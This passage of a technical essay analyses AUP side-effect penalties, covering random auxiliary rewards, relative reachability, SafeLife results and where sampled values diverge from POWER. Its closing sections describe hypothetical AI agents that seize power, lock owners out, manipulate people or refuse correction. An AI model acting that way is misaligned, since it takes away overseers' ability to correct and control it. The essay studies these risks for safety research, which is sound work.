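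A pass or fail on one side effect therefore shows only whether the penalty for one action exceeded the penalty for another by enough to change the agent's route, which doesn't measure a correlation. Five random rewards correctly rank one option against three about 95% of the time, even though the correlation in that case is only 0.21. The gridworld results seem to rule out the possibility that random rewards contain no usable information about this kind of damage, but they are compatible with nearly any positive correlation.

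### Do random rewards work by covering states?

Turner has also considered a rival explanation, that AUP works by roughly preserving the agent's access to states. Each random reward is highest in a few states, and enough rewards together cover most of the world. If this is right, a world with a billion states should need far more rewards than a small gridworld.

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, covers every state explicitly. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

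R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

(1/|S|) × sum over states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γ = 1, the penalty depends only on which states the agent can reach. Breaking the first vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases.

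AUP becomes relative reachability if it counts only losses, has one auxiliary reward for every state (worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere), and lets the agent collect each reward only once per episode. The two also behave alike in small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues compared them on three levels, with 20 random seeds for each combination of settings. In a level with the same crate problem as Options, both came close to the best possible score, while a simpler measure scored 0. With the stepwise baseline, both did well on all three levels.

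Turner and colleagues predicted that relative reachability would pass all five of their levels if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, and they credited AUP's better results to those design choices. The gridworlds therefore can't distinguish random rewards from full coverage.

The two measures diverge as worlds grow. In a room with ten vases, each of the 1,024 combinations of intact and broken vases is a state. Breaking one vase removes half of the combinations, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/2. With independent uniform rewards on states, the average loss is only 0.00097, as calculated earlier, and drawing more rewards brings the penalty closer to that figure rather than to 1/2.

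If the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, the chance that a randomly sampled reward function shows a loss equals the share of states that the action makes unreachable. That share is the relative reachability penalty with γ = 1.

Larger worlds don't necessarily need more random rewards. A pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a large country than for a small one, because accuracy depends on the size of the sample. Similarly, five random rewards have a 97% chance of detecting the broken vase whether the room has two vases or ten. Larger worlds would need more rewards if the damage removed a smaller share of their states. If an action closes off one room in a building with N rooms, a 95% chance of detecting the loss takes about 3N rewards, or 299 for a hundred rooms.

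When Turner and colleagues moved to the much larger worlds of SafeLife, they used a single auxiliary reward. A good result with one reward is evidence that the rewards don't have to cover every state individually, though they may still need to cover states more loosely. For large worlds, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the agent partial credit for reaching states that resemble the target, or checking only a representative set of states. One target can then represent a whole region, and the number of targets needed depends on how many different kinds of situation the world contains.

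They propose these shortcuts because exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds. With 1,000 states, it requires a million reachability values, one for each ordered pair of states. Using five auxiliary rewards instead, with five actions, requires 25,000 Q-values for the same states.

A designer can also choose rewards somewhat relevant to the task instead of drawing more at random. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with factory equipment. They speculate that reusing the Q-values from those three tasks in a later, more ambitious task would penalize the agent for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, but they didn't test this.

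### Measuring the correlation directly

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how well a single random reward function tracks power, although an ordinary computer could calculate this for a small gridworld. The sampling bounds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describe how quickly an average over many random reward functions converges, but not how closely a single one agrees with that average.

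A researcher could list every state and action in such a world, along with where the action and the no-op each lead. They could then draw about 10,000 reward functions, solve the world for each, and average the signed change in attainable value per step for every action. If rewards are between 0 and 1, each change is between -1 and 1, so the standard error of each average is at most 0.01. For a far-sighted agent, these averages are good estimates of the changes in POWER. The researcher should group actions separately if their estimated change is smaller than its standard error, because the sign of the change is unknown.

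The researcher then needs perhaps 1,000 new reward functions that are not in the averages, because reusing the old ones would compare each reward partly with itself. For each new reward, the researcher checks whether the change for each action has the same sign as the change in power, and whether the reward ranks the actions in a similar order as power does.

Ties need a separate count, as some results from the model of lasting states show.

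| What the action does | Change in POWER | Draws showing a loss | Draws showing a gain | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 2 of 3 options | −0.250 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Swaps 3 options for 1 other | −0.250 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Removes 1 of 10 options | −0.009 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Swaps 10 options for 9 others | −0.009 | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Removing one option in ten would look like the worst case in the table, with 10% agreement, if the researcher counted ties as errors, but it would look perfect if they left ties out. A tie means that the reward gives no warning, while a misplaced gain can push a signed estimate of power in the wrong direction.

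Large and small changes in power also need separate results. Most actions in a gridworld are reversible steps that hardly affect power, so a sampled reward that gets their sign wrong does little harm. Pooling them with the rest could hide excellent agreement on the few actions that matter. In a level with an off switch, pooling could instead overstate agreement, because shutdown lowers attainable value under almost every reward and could produce a high overall correlation by itself. That correlation would not show that the same rewards are sensitive to a small change such as a broken vase.

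Repeating the comparison with averages over five and thirty new rewards would test the correlation formula. The researcher could also enlarge the world, adding rooms in one version and breakable objects in another, and count how many rewards are needed to detect the loss of one room or one object. If the number of rewards needed depends on the share of states lost, it should rise in proportion to the number of rooms but stay constant as objects are added.

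## One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues reduced side effects in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, whereas the hardest of the 2019 gridworlds had needed about five. SafeLife levels have billions of states and many possible side effects, compared with dozens of states and one possible side effect in each gridworld level. How much the SafeLife result supports random rewards in general depends on how they made that one reward, which was less random than its description suggests.

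### Levels built on the Game of Life

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turned Conway's Game of Life into a test of side effects. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at the same time. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. Under these rules, some patterns never change, some oscillate, and some spread chaotically.

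In SafeLife, an agent walks around this grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so walking up to an oscillating pattern can ruin it. Levels may contain walls, crates the agent can push, and spawners that produce new yellow cells at random. The agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area, one point for each red cell it removes, and one point for reaching the exit. It loses points if its work is undone. The agent earns nothing for green patterns, but many are fragile and lie in its way.

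The side-effect score measures how much the agent changed the green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run for 1,000 steps after the episode ends, do the same with a copy in which the agent never acted, and compare how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the smallest total change that turns one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for a long distance. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Destroying a stable block of four cells therefore adds 4 to the score, which matches Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb for one disturbed pattern.

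The agent doesn't see this score during training. Wainwright and Eckersley say it would be cheating to penalize an agent specifically for disturbing green cells. The later SafeLife benchmark page at Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, likewise requires a penalty to apply to all cell types.

Nobody measured the agent's POWER in these levels. The experiment therefore tests the claim that preserving a sampled reward's value also preserves things people care about. It provides little evidence about whether that value tracks power.

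### From screen images to an auxiliary reward

Turner and colleagues built the reward from images of the game, in three stages. Drawing an independent reward for every state, as in the gridworlds, would not have worked because the agent couldn't have learned the Q-values, and they would hardly have changed when one pattern out of many broke.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random, spending 12,500 steps in each of eight levels, and stores the screen images. Turner and colleagues shrink these images, convert them to grayscale, and use them to train a variational autoencoder. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder that learns to rebuild the image from them. Here the encoder compresses each image into just one number, so training favors whichever number helps most in rebuilding the images.

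That number becomes the auxiliary reward. If the encoder turns the current screen into 0.7, the agent receives an auxiliary reward of 0.7 for that step. The agent then spends 1 million steps learning to maximize this reward, while a network learns the corresponding Q-values.

In the last stage, Turner and colleagues freeze the Q-network and train a new agent on the actual task for 3.9 million steps, applying the AUP penalty for the single auxiliary reward at every step. They raise λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent mostly learns the task at first and then learns to do it with less disturbance. If the penalty is too heavy, the agent stands still. The three stages add up to 5 million steps, the same as for an ordinary agent, but take about 8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 6.

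Turner and colleagues call the result a single randomly generated reward function, but when the encoder produces a single number, the only randomness comes from the agent's random steps and the training of the networks. The reward reflects regularities in the game's images and generally gives similar images similar values, so the earlier calculations for independent draws don't apply to it. The version that *Attainable Utility Preservation* described in early 2020 was somewhat closer to a random draw, because its encoder produced 16 numbers and the reward was a randomly weighted sum of them.

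Preparing the penalty also takes 1.1 million steps during which nothing restrains the agent. It first acts at random, then tries to maximize the encoder's output regardless of the damage to the green patterns. This damage doesn't matter in a simulator, but a factory robot would break a lot of equipment during the same training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP agents can still make expensive mistakes while training.

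### Results on four tasks

The baseline agent was trained only on the task reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The AUP agent used the same algorithm. Three of the four tasks, append-still-easy, append-still and append-spawn, reward building patterns in the blue areas. Append-still has more green cells than append-still-easy, and append-spawn adds the yellow spawners. The fourth task, prune-still-easy, rewards removing red cells.

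The table gives the AUP agent's results relative to PPO at the end of training.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% |

On append-spawn, the AUP agent also took only 67% as long as PPO to finish. On append-still, it was much slower, averaging about 780 steps per episode compared with 472 for PPO.

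Wainwright and Eckersley found that their own penalty almost always reduced performance, and they expected a trade-off between performance and safety. Turner and colleagues reply that such a trade-off may hold for optimal agents but needn't for agents that are still imperfect after training, which could improve on both performance and safety. Their append-spawn result is an example of this.

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, then used them on the other three tasks. The largest reduction in side effects was therefore on the task they used for tuning. The 39% reduction on append-spawn seems more impressive, because the level is chaotic and they did no further tuning for it, although every agent first trained for 2 million steps on append-still-easy levels.

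They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, so these figures don't show how it would behave on new ones. For each task they generated four sets of eight levels and ran 18 trainings, five on each of three sets and three on the fourth. Runs on the same set share its peculiarities, so the 18 runs are closer to four independent samples of possible levels than to 18. The results in their appendix vary noticeably from set to set. A conference reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper noted that several of the main results overlap heavily, which made the size of the benefit hard to judge.

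Another reviewer asked whether longer training would let the agent overfit the single auxiliary reward and cause more damage. Extending three runs from 5 million to 15 million steps lowered side effects by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but raised them by 17% on append-spawn.

### Random weights on the screen

Turner and colleagues also tried computing an auxiliary reward without an encoder, as a random projection of the shrunken image. This is closer to a reward that nobody chose.

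It did little on three of the four tasks. On append-still-easy it caused as many side effects as DQN trained without a penalty, and earned less than the encoder version. On prune-still-easy it matched PPO in both reward and side effects, and on append-still it did slightly worse than the encoder version on both. On append-spawn, however, it earned as much as the encoder version and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. (One sentence in the paper says that the projection did extremely poorly on append-spawn, but the detailed results and the discussion both say that it did well.)

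The projection's weak result could come from a less informative reward than the encoder's, as Turner and colleagues suggest, or just from a penalty of the wrong size. The comparison may not be fair, because λ is 0.001 for the projection but rises to 0.1 for the encoder, and the two rewards have different scales. The encoder's reward is a single compressed number, while the projection's is a sum over many pixels.

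Turner and colleagues drew the projection's weights at random between 0 and 1, so none of them was negative. Any projection drawn this way mostly measures the total brightness of the screen. Suppose the agent destroys a pattern and 25 pixels each become darker by one unit. The reward then falls by 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 across draws. If the agent moves the pattern instead, the average change is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.0. Drawing a second projection would therefore add little. The projection's success on append-spawn is evidence that attainable brightness was a useful signal there, but weaker evidence about random rewards in general.

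### Counting changed cells

A much simpler penalty, which needs no auxiliary reward, subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every cell that differs from its state at the start of the level. Wainwright and Eckersley used this penalty as a baseline and did not expect it to work in changing environments.

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, it always earned less reward than AUP, but it was good at preventing side effects on the three tasks without spawners. Both did well on append-still-easy, and it caused fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still. When nothing else moves, the number of changed cells is closely related to the number of disturbed green cells. These three tasks therefore can't show that AUP avoids damage because it measures what the agent can still attain, since a penalty based on counting changes also prevents damage there.

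In append-spawn, the yellow cells keep changing whatever the agent does. The agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, while AUP earned more than PPO and caused 39% of PPO's side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley had seen worse behavior in a task that combines red cells with spawners. A penalty of 0.5 per changed cell raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 9% to 91% of the maximum, because the agent tried to restore the level to its starting state. Some of their agents destroyed the spawners instead.

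AUP has two advantages over the simple penalty here. Its stepwise baseline avoids penalizing the agent for what the spawners do, and in theory it penalizes the agent only slightly for changes the agent can reverse. The experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered more, because the two penalties differ in both respects.

### More levels, more numbers and more rewards

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy, averaging over the last 100 episodes of five runs on each of three new sets of levels. At the default setting, side effects were now 52% of PPO's, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. Both figures describe the same method on the same task, so neither is very precise.

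In one group of tests, the agent trained on more than eight levels. The table shows the results with an encoder that produces one number.

| Training levels | PPO side effects | AUP side effects | AUP as a share of PPO | AUP reward as a share of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 | 2.19 | 52% | 98% |
| 16 | 4.45 | 2.89 | 65% | 80% |
| 32 | 4.12 | 3.01 | 73% | 76% |
| A new level every episode | 5.04 | 3.93 | 78% | 81% |

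In the bottom row, the study's closest approximation to a test on unfamiliar levels, AUP removes only about a fifth of the side effects. With new levels, an encoder that produces 16 numbers does equally well on side effects and earns 32.0 points, against 32.1 for PPO. AUP therefore still reduces side effects without repeated levels, and with almost no loss of reward, but by far less than in the headline figures.

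With eight levels, encoders that produced 4, 16 and 64 numbers had side-effect scores of 2.52, 2.91 and 2.49, all worse than the 2.19 for a single number. Turner and colleagues report that rewards built from more numbers were harder for the agent to learn. A reviewer of their paper objected that this makes the comparison uninterpretable, since either the richer reward or a poorly learned Q-network could explain the worse scores.

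Increasing the number of auxiliary rewards or the weight of the penalty had larger effects.

| Setting | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 auxiliary reward, final λ = 0.1 (default) | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| Final λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| Final λ = 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
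| Final λ = 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With eight auxiliary rewards, the agent caused fewer side effects than with one, but only because it accomplished almost nothing. A heavier penalty also reduced side effects mainly by making the agent less active. The default agent caused 0.07 points of side effects per point of reward, about half as many as PPO. Raising the penalty weight λ above the default increased this ratio to 0.08 at λ = 0.5 and 0.11 at λ = 1.

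The decline with four and eight rewards surprised Turner and colleagues, since additional rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting task performance. Their description of the method suggests a partial explanation. They varied the number of rewards but left the encoder at its default output of one number. If all the rewards came from the same encoder, then all eight were that number, or at most that number multiplied by different positive weights, so together they contained no more information than one reward. The sweep therefore doesn't test whether a larger and more varied sample would help in SafeLife, and it doesn't contradict the sampling arguments for independent rewards. It remains unclear why adding copies would make the results worse.

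### Are values correlated across rewards?

If attainable values are heavily correlated across rewards, as Turner and colleagues suspect, the choice of auxiliary reward shouldn't matter much, as long as the agent can learn it.

The random projection's success on append-spawn fits the hypothesis, and its weak results elsewhere don't count heavily against it, given the doubts about λ. Using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward, as a reviewer suggested, was more informative. The agent earned about as much as PPO and caused about as many side effects. The task reward depends only on gray cells in blue areas, so it is hardly affected by the loss of a green pattern elsewhere. Whatever correlation exists therefore doesn't extend to every learnable reward in SafeLife, though it may still be strong among rewards that depend on the whole screen.

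### What the encoder may have registered

A rival explanation is that the encoder happened to produce a number that responds to the fragile patterns. This wouldn't be very surprising, because the agent creates and destroys cells during its random steps, so the amount and arrangement of living cells is one of the main ways the stored images differ. An encoder that can output only one number might well represent that difference. The auxiliary agent would then learn how many living cells it could create or remove, and breaking a pattern could change that amount.

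On this view, the method should work less well when one number must describe more varied levels, and the results with 16, 32 and unlimited levels fit this. Turner and colleagues explain the falling reward the same way. Results should also differ between tasks and between sets of levels, because the number most useful for rebuilding images would differ. They did vary in both ways, but many other explanations also predict this.

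The paper doesn't report what the encoder's number tracks. A researcher could find out with little effort by comparing it with the number of green cells, the number of living cells of all colors, the agent's position and which level the agent is in. If it mostly reflects the agent's position, this explanation fails.

Another control would penalize the immediate change in the encoder's output, without using Q-values. If that agent did as well as AUP, AUP's success would not depend on attainable value. Testing AUP on SafeLife's navigation levels, which Turner and colleagues did not do, would be even more informative. These levels contain robust yellow patterns that grow back after a disturbance and fragile green ones that don't. An agent sensitive only to changes on the screen has little reason to prefer walking through the yellow patterns, but an agent that preserves attainable value should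 prefer it if its auxiliary reward depends on such patterns at all.

### A penalty that speeds up learning

The AUP agent learned its task surprisingly fast. On append-still-easy, PPO needed 2 million steps to reach its final level. The AUP agent began training on the task at step 1.1 million, caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million and passed it by 2.8 million. It therefore took about 1.4 million steps to reach the level PPO reached in 2 million. Turner and colleagues trained a new agent for the last stage, so it kept no skills from the auxiliary stage.

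The paper suggests that the penalty acts as reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards that guide an agent towards good behavior before it has discovered the main reward. Designers usually need to know the task to shape rewards well. Here the penalty might discourage chaotic disturbances that also interfere with building stable patterns, although the paper doesn't test this.

Shaping would explain the speed and the 111% reward on append-spawn, but not the lower reward on append-still. It also doesn't explain by itself why the agent spares green patterns, which earn no task reward. A more efficient agent may disturb fewer of them, but Wainwright and Eckersley found that side effects stopped falling after the beginning of training, even as their agents became more efficient. Shaping seems to be an additional effect of the penalty more than a replacement for the other explanations.

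### Errors in the learned Q-values

All these explanations assume that the Q-network is reasonably accurate. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes the penalized quantity in SafeLife as on-policy value, which is the value of what the auxiliary agent would actually do rather than the best it could do. If that agent never learned to rebuild a certain pattern, the penalty can't reflect the loss of the ability to rebuild it. The network also learned from places the auxiliary agent visited, so it may be less accurate if the task agent goes elsewhere.

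The penalty is also unusually sensitive to error, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, a typical Q-value is about 17 when γ is 0.97. A 3% error in one Q-value is then about 0.5, which is half the largest true penalty for a step that can be reversed in one move. Errors in either direction also add to the penalty, because AUP uses the absolute difference. Only doing nothing is unaffected, since its penalty is zero by definition.

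Noise of this kind might explain why the agent stood still when given eight copies of one reward. Suppose the eight networks make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and a harmless action has a true gap of zero. With one network, the penalty falls below 0.2σ for about 16% of such actions, so the agent can often find a move with almost no penalty. With eight, the average penalty is almost never that low and usually stays near 0.8σ, so the agent does best to stand still. However, this explanation doesn't fit the result with four rewards. That agent earned less than a third of the default reward but caused 72% more side effects, and an agent that merely moved less should have caused fewer.

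The default agent earned 98% of PPO's reward with about half the side effects, and the append-spawn agent earned more than PPO. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce these results, because a penalty based on pure noise could reduce side effects only by luck or by making the agent less active. It seems more likely that the Q-network contained a usable signal about living cells and that errors limited how heavily the designers could weight that signal.

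### Later work

A brief search of work from 2021 to 2026 found no independent re-run of the one-reward result. *Be Considerate* (2021), on agents that take account of others' future abilities, cites the original study when it reports that AUP worked well in SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) does report results on levels its agents had not trained on, but it trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, so it doesn't test auxiliary rewards.

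Turner's 2022 dissertation reprints the SafeLife study but leaves its questions open: why one reward was enough, why more than two did poorly, and how much the penalty helped through shaping. The dissertation's additional AUP experiments return to two gridworlds, with 20 randomly generated rewards.

Turner had expected AUP to scale, but he thought it would take more engineering. In a post on the results, he wrote that he was still somewhat pessimistic about using such penalties directly on artificial general intelligence. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: designers have to compute optimal Q-functions for the auxiliary rewards, they have no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and they get no formal guarantee of how often the agent will violate that level.

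## When the sampled value and power come apart

A sampled reward can mislead even when the designers have chosen a sensible distribution, set a high discount rate, allowed for delayed effects and trained accurate Q-values. Sometimes the sampled value differs from POWER, the average it is meant to estimate, and drawing more rewards will help. In other cases the sampled value is close to POWER, but POWER doesn't capture what people were worried about, and a larger sample won't fix that.

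### Rare large gains and common small losses

POWER is an average over reward functions, so an action can raise it by greatly increasing the value under a few of them, even if it slightly lowers the value under many others. Suppose a robot can walk straight into any of nine rooms, or first spend 13 steps fetching the key to a tenth. The key is available only now. Each auxiliary reward gives 1 per step in one room, which the designer picks at random from the ten, and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.996, the delay from fetching the key lowers the value by about 0.05 per step under nine of these rewards, but under the reward for the tenth room, fetching the key raises it by about 0.95 per step.

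With that gain rounded up to 1 for simplicity, the average change is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, so the robot's power rises. But a single sampled reward function shows a loss 90% of the time. If the designer draws five, all five show a loss 59% of the time. Even the average of twenty has the wrong sign 12% of the time.

The size of AUP's penalty is just as unreliable here. Averaged over all rewards, the absolute change is 0.145. With one auxiliary reward, nine draws out of ten give a penalty of 0.05, about a third of that average, and one in ten gives a penalty of 1, about seven times the average. A designer who tunes λ on one draw may find the penalty far too weak or far too strong on the next.

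Independent uniform rewards don't cause this problem in the model of lasting states, because the situation with more options has the higher value more often and by a larger margin. The problem requires a lopsided distribution, such as one where each reward function gives reward in only one state. A designer can check for it by comparing the mean and median of the sampled changes. If they have opposite signs, or if leaving out the largest change reverses the sign of the mean, the sample is too small to show whether power rose or fell.

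### What an agent could attain and what it would do

A similar mistake is to look at what an agent with the sampled reward would do instead of what it could attain. On AXRP, Turner imagined being able to teleport anywhere on earth except one location, with an upgrade that takes one time step and adds that location. The upgrade slightly increases a person's power, but it is a poor first move for most goals, because anyone who wants to be at one of the other locations does best to go there at once. With 99 ordinary locations and independent rewards, upgrading first would be best for about one reward function in a hundred.

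Turner and colleagues prove the same point with a small environment in which an agent first goes north or north-east. For a far-sighted agent with independent uniform rewards, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. It gives access to three lasting outcomes, but the agent can reach two of them faster by going north-east, so north is optimal only when the third outcome is the best. Turner and colleagues explain that an action's chance of being optimal reflects something like the median attainable value, while POWER reflects the mean.

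A researcher who sampled reward functions and recorded which way the optimal agent went would conclude, two times in three, that north-east gives more power. Comparing attainable values avoids this error. In the long run, the northern state is worth an average of 1/4 more per step under one reward function in three, and the two states tie under the others. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, the exact difference in POWER. AUP compares values, so the detour doesn't cause this error, though the values will often be equal.

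### Agents that already have many options

Suppose an agent that can stay in any of 100 states gains access to 10 more. If a reward function gives each state an independent, uniform reward from 0 to 1, the agent's optimal value changes only when the best state is one of the new ones, which happens 9% of the time. With five such reward functions, the optimal value changes for at least one of them 38% of the time. Drawing more reward functions would make the gain easier to detect, but POWER only rises from 0.990 to 0.991.

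Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the highest reward in any state, averaged over reward functions. An agent reaches this limit if it can get to every state in one step and stay there. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is at most 1, so an agent with 100 states it can stay in is within 0.01 of the greatest power any agent could have.

If this agent went on to gain a million lasting states, the value it could attain would change for almost every sampled reward, but the average penalty would still be below 0.01 per step. With the scaling and default λ of the 2019 gridworlds, that penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing its task. The penalty for falling from 100 lasting states to 9 would be nine times as large. A bounded uniform distribution therefore makes AUP much better at discouraging an agent from crippling itself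 than at discouraging a capable agent from becoming far more capable.

If the designer draws each reward from a distribution with no upper limit, such as an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of n rewards averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit as n increases.

| Change in lasting states | Average gain, uniform rewards | Average gain, exponential rewards | Chance that one draw shows it |
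|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 to 110 | 0.0009 | 0.095 | 9% |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 0.0099 | 9.2 | 99.99% |

The last column is the same for both distributions because it depends only on which state ranks highest. Exponential rewards therefore penalize large gains in power heavily without making small gains easier to detect. They are also unbounded, so they fall outside Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER, which requires bounded rewards, and the sampling bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality no longer apply.

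A designer can check how close an agent is to the maximum possible value by dividing its attainable value per step by the highest reward in each sampled function. If the ratio is near 1 for most functions, a further gain in power can add almost nothing to the penalty.

### Options the agent can't find

POWER credits an agent with every possible plan, including those it could never discover. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has a person choosing a winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win the lottery.

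One formal example has an enormous number of actions, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. With independent uniform rewards, a far-sighted agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the single actions that lead to the third and fourth states. On the right it can then reach only the fifth state, worth 1/2 on average, so in practice it has more power on the left.

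To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows. In this example, its value at the starting state is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once the agent can find three of the final states, and 5/6 once it can find all five. The agent gains power by learning, even though its environment doesn't change.

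The value of a sampled reward measures theoretical power if the designer calculates it exactly, and something closer to practical power if a trained network estimates it. A network that stops learning too early will miss the agent's later gains in skill. In SafeLife, the frozen auxiliary Q-values couldn't reflect skills that the agent picked up while training on its task. Retraining the auxiliary agent from the task agent's final skills would show whether this matters. If the auxiliary agent could then earn much more reward, the frozen values were out of date.

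### Damage outside the agent's reach

Suppose a warehouse robot empties solvent into a drain and kills the fish in a river it will never visit. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on shelves, boxes and the robot's position, their attainable values stay the same, so the penalty is zero.

Adding the river to the model doesn't necessarily help. If every complete description of the world gets its own random reward, the robot has exchanged all its options with living fish for equally many with dead fish. Its POWER is unchanged, so even a perfect measurement of its power would not detect the damage. The average penalty is also tiny if the robot has many options, as with any such exchange.

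In 2021 Turner limited his optimism about AUP for this reason. He still expected it to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for systems below human level, where one agent serves one person. This expectation applied to agents that physically handle nearby objects, because damage to those objects changes the agent's auxiliary values. He expected trouble for agents without a physical body and thought effects on the other side of the world would be harder to catch.

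The restriction makes sense because a robot may have to walk around nearby objects, pick them up or use them, so damaging them tends to change what it can do. A program that sends emails has no such surroundings. It can cause harm through what the recipients do and still be able to send the same emails as before.

Even for a robot, distant changes have less effect on the sampled values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent finds around it, a change that stays at least d steps away can alter attainable value by at most a fraction γ^d of the maximum. For damage 100 steps away, this limit is 67% at γ = 0.996 but only 5% at γ = 0.97, the discount factor used in SafeLife. Hidden damage can also have little effect on the values. If a robot cracks a pipe inside a wall and its rewards depend on camera images, the values may not change until water comes through.

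A designer can test whether the sampled rewards miss part of the world by planting known damage at increasing distances from the agent, or behind a wall, and recalculating the auxiliary values each time. If the values don't change, sampling more rewards from the same distribution won't help. The designer has to include the missing part of the world in the rewards, in a form that the agent's actions can affect.

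### Whose options the agent preserves

Suppose the robot and its owner are both in the kitchen, and the robot changes the lock on the workshop so that only the robot can open it. The robot can still stay in either room, so its POWER remains 2/3 and its value under every sampled reward stays the same. The owner's POWER, measured in the same way, falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

Turner's defence of measuring the robot's abilities instead of the owner's depended on people still being able to correct the robot. Later in the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that AUP is more useful the more readily an agent accepts correction. Turner agreed, and said an agent nobody can correct would just keep pursuing its imperfect goal, or a modest version of it. The change of lock matters little to the owner if the robot will open the workshop when ordered, but it shuts the owner out if the robot ignores orders.

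AUP only partly secures this condition. Turner thought some versions make an agent much more willing to accept being switched off. He didn't think AUP discourages manipulation, except where an agent would manipulate people to gain power. He also would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

The relationship between one agent's power and another's is also unclear. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. The lock example shows that an agent can also take power away from someone without gaining any by its own measure.

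The obvious alternative is to measure the power of people directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that has no task reward at all and tries to increase human power, which they define for a person h in state s as

W_h(s) = log₂ [sum over goals g of V_h(s, g)^ζ]

V_h(s, g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g, given a model of how people behave and what the robot will do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and is set to 2 in the experiment. A person who can choose among k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. If the person can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, they can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(4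 × 1/4), or 0 bits. The power of the owner in the kitchen falls from 1 bit to 0 when the robot changes the lock.

This measure doesn't level off as POWER does with uniform rewards. Doubling the number of goals a person can reliably achieve always adds 1 bit, whether the person starts with one or a million. The measure also allows for human error. POWER assumes the agent chooses perfectly, so extra options can never lower it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes as their options increase, so the robot would avoid overwhelming them. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably a person picks the right one. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options.

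Heitzig and Potham start from the sum of −2^(−W) over everybody to combine several people's power. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes −1, and the total is below −1 however much power the other person gains. The robot therefore can't make up for locking out one owner by giving another owner more rooms.

In a small gridworld test, a locked door blocked a person's way, and the robot wasn't told where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The objective can therefore lead a robot to help without knowing the person's goal, but one layout with one person is little evidence of how it would behave in larger worlds.

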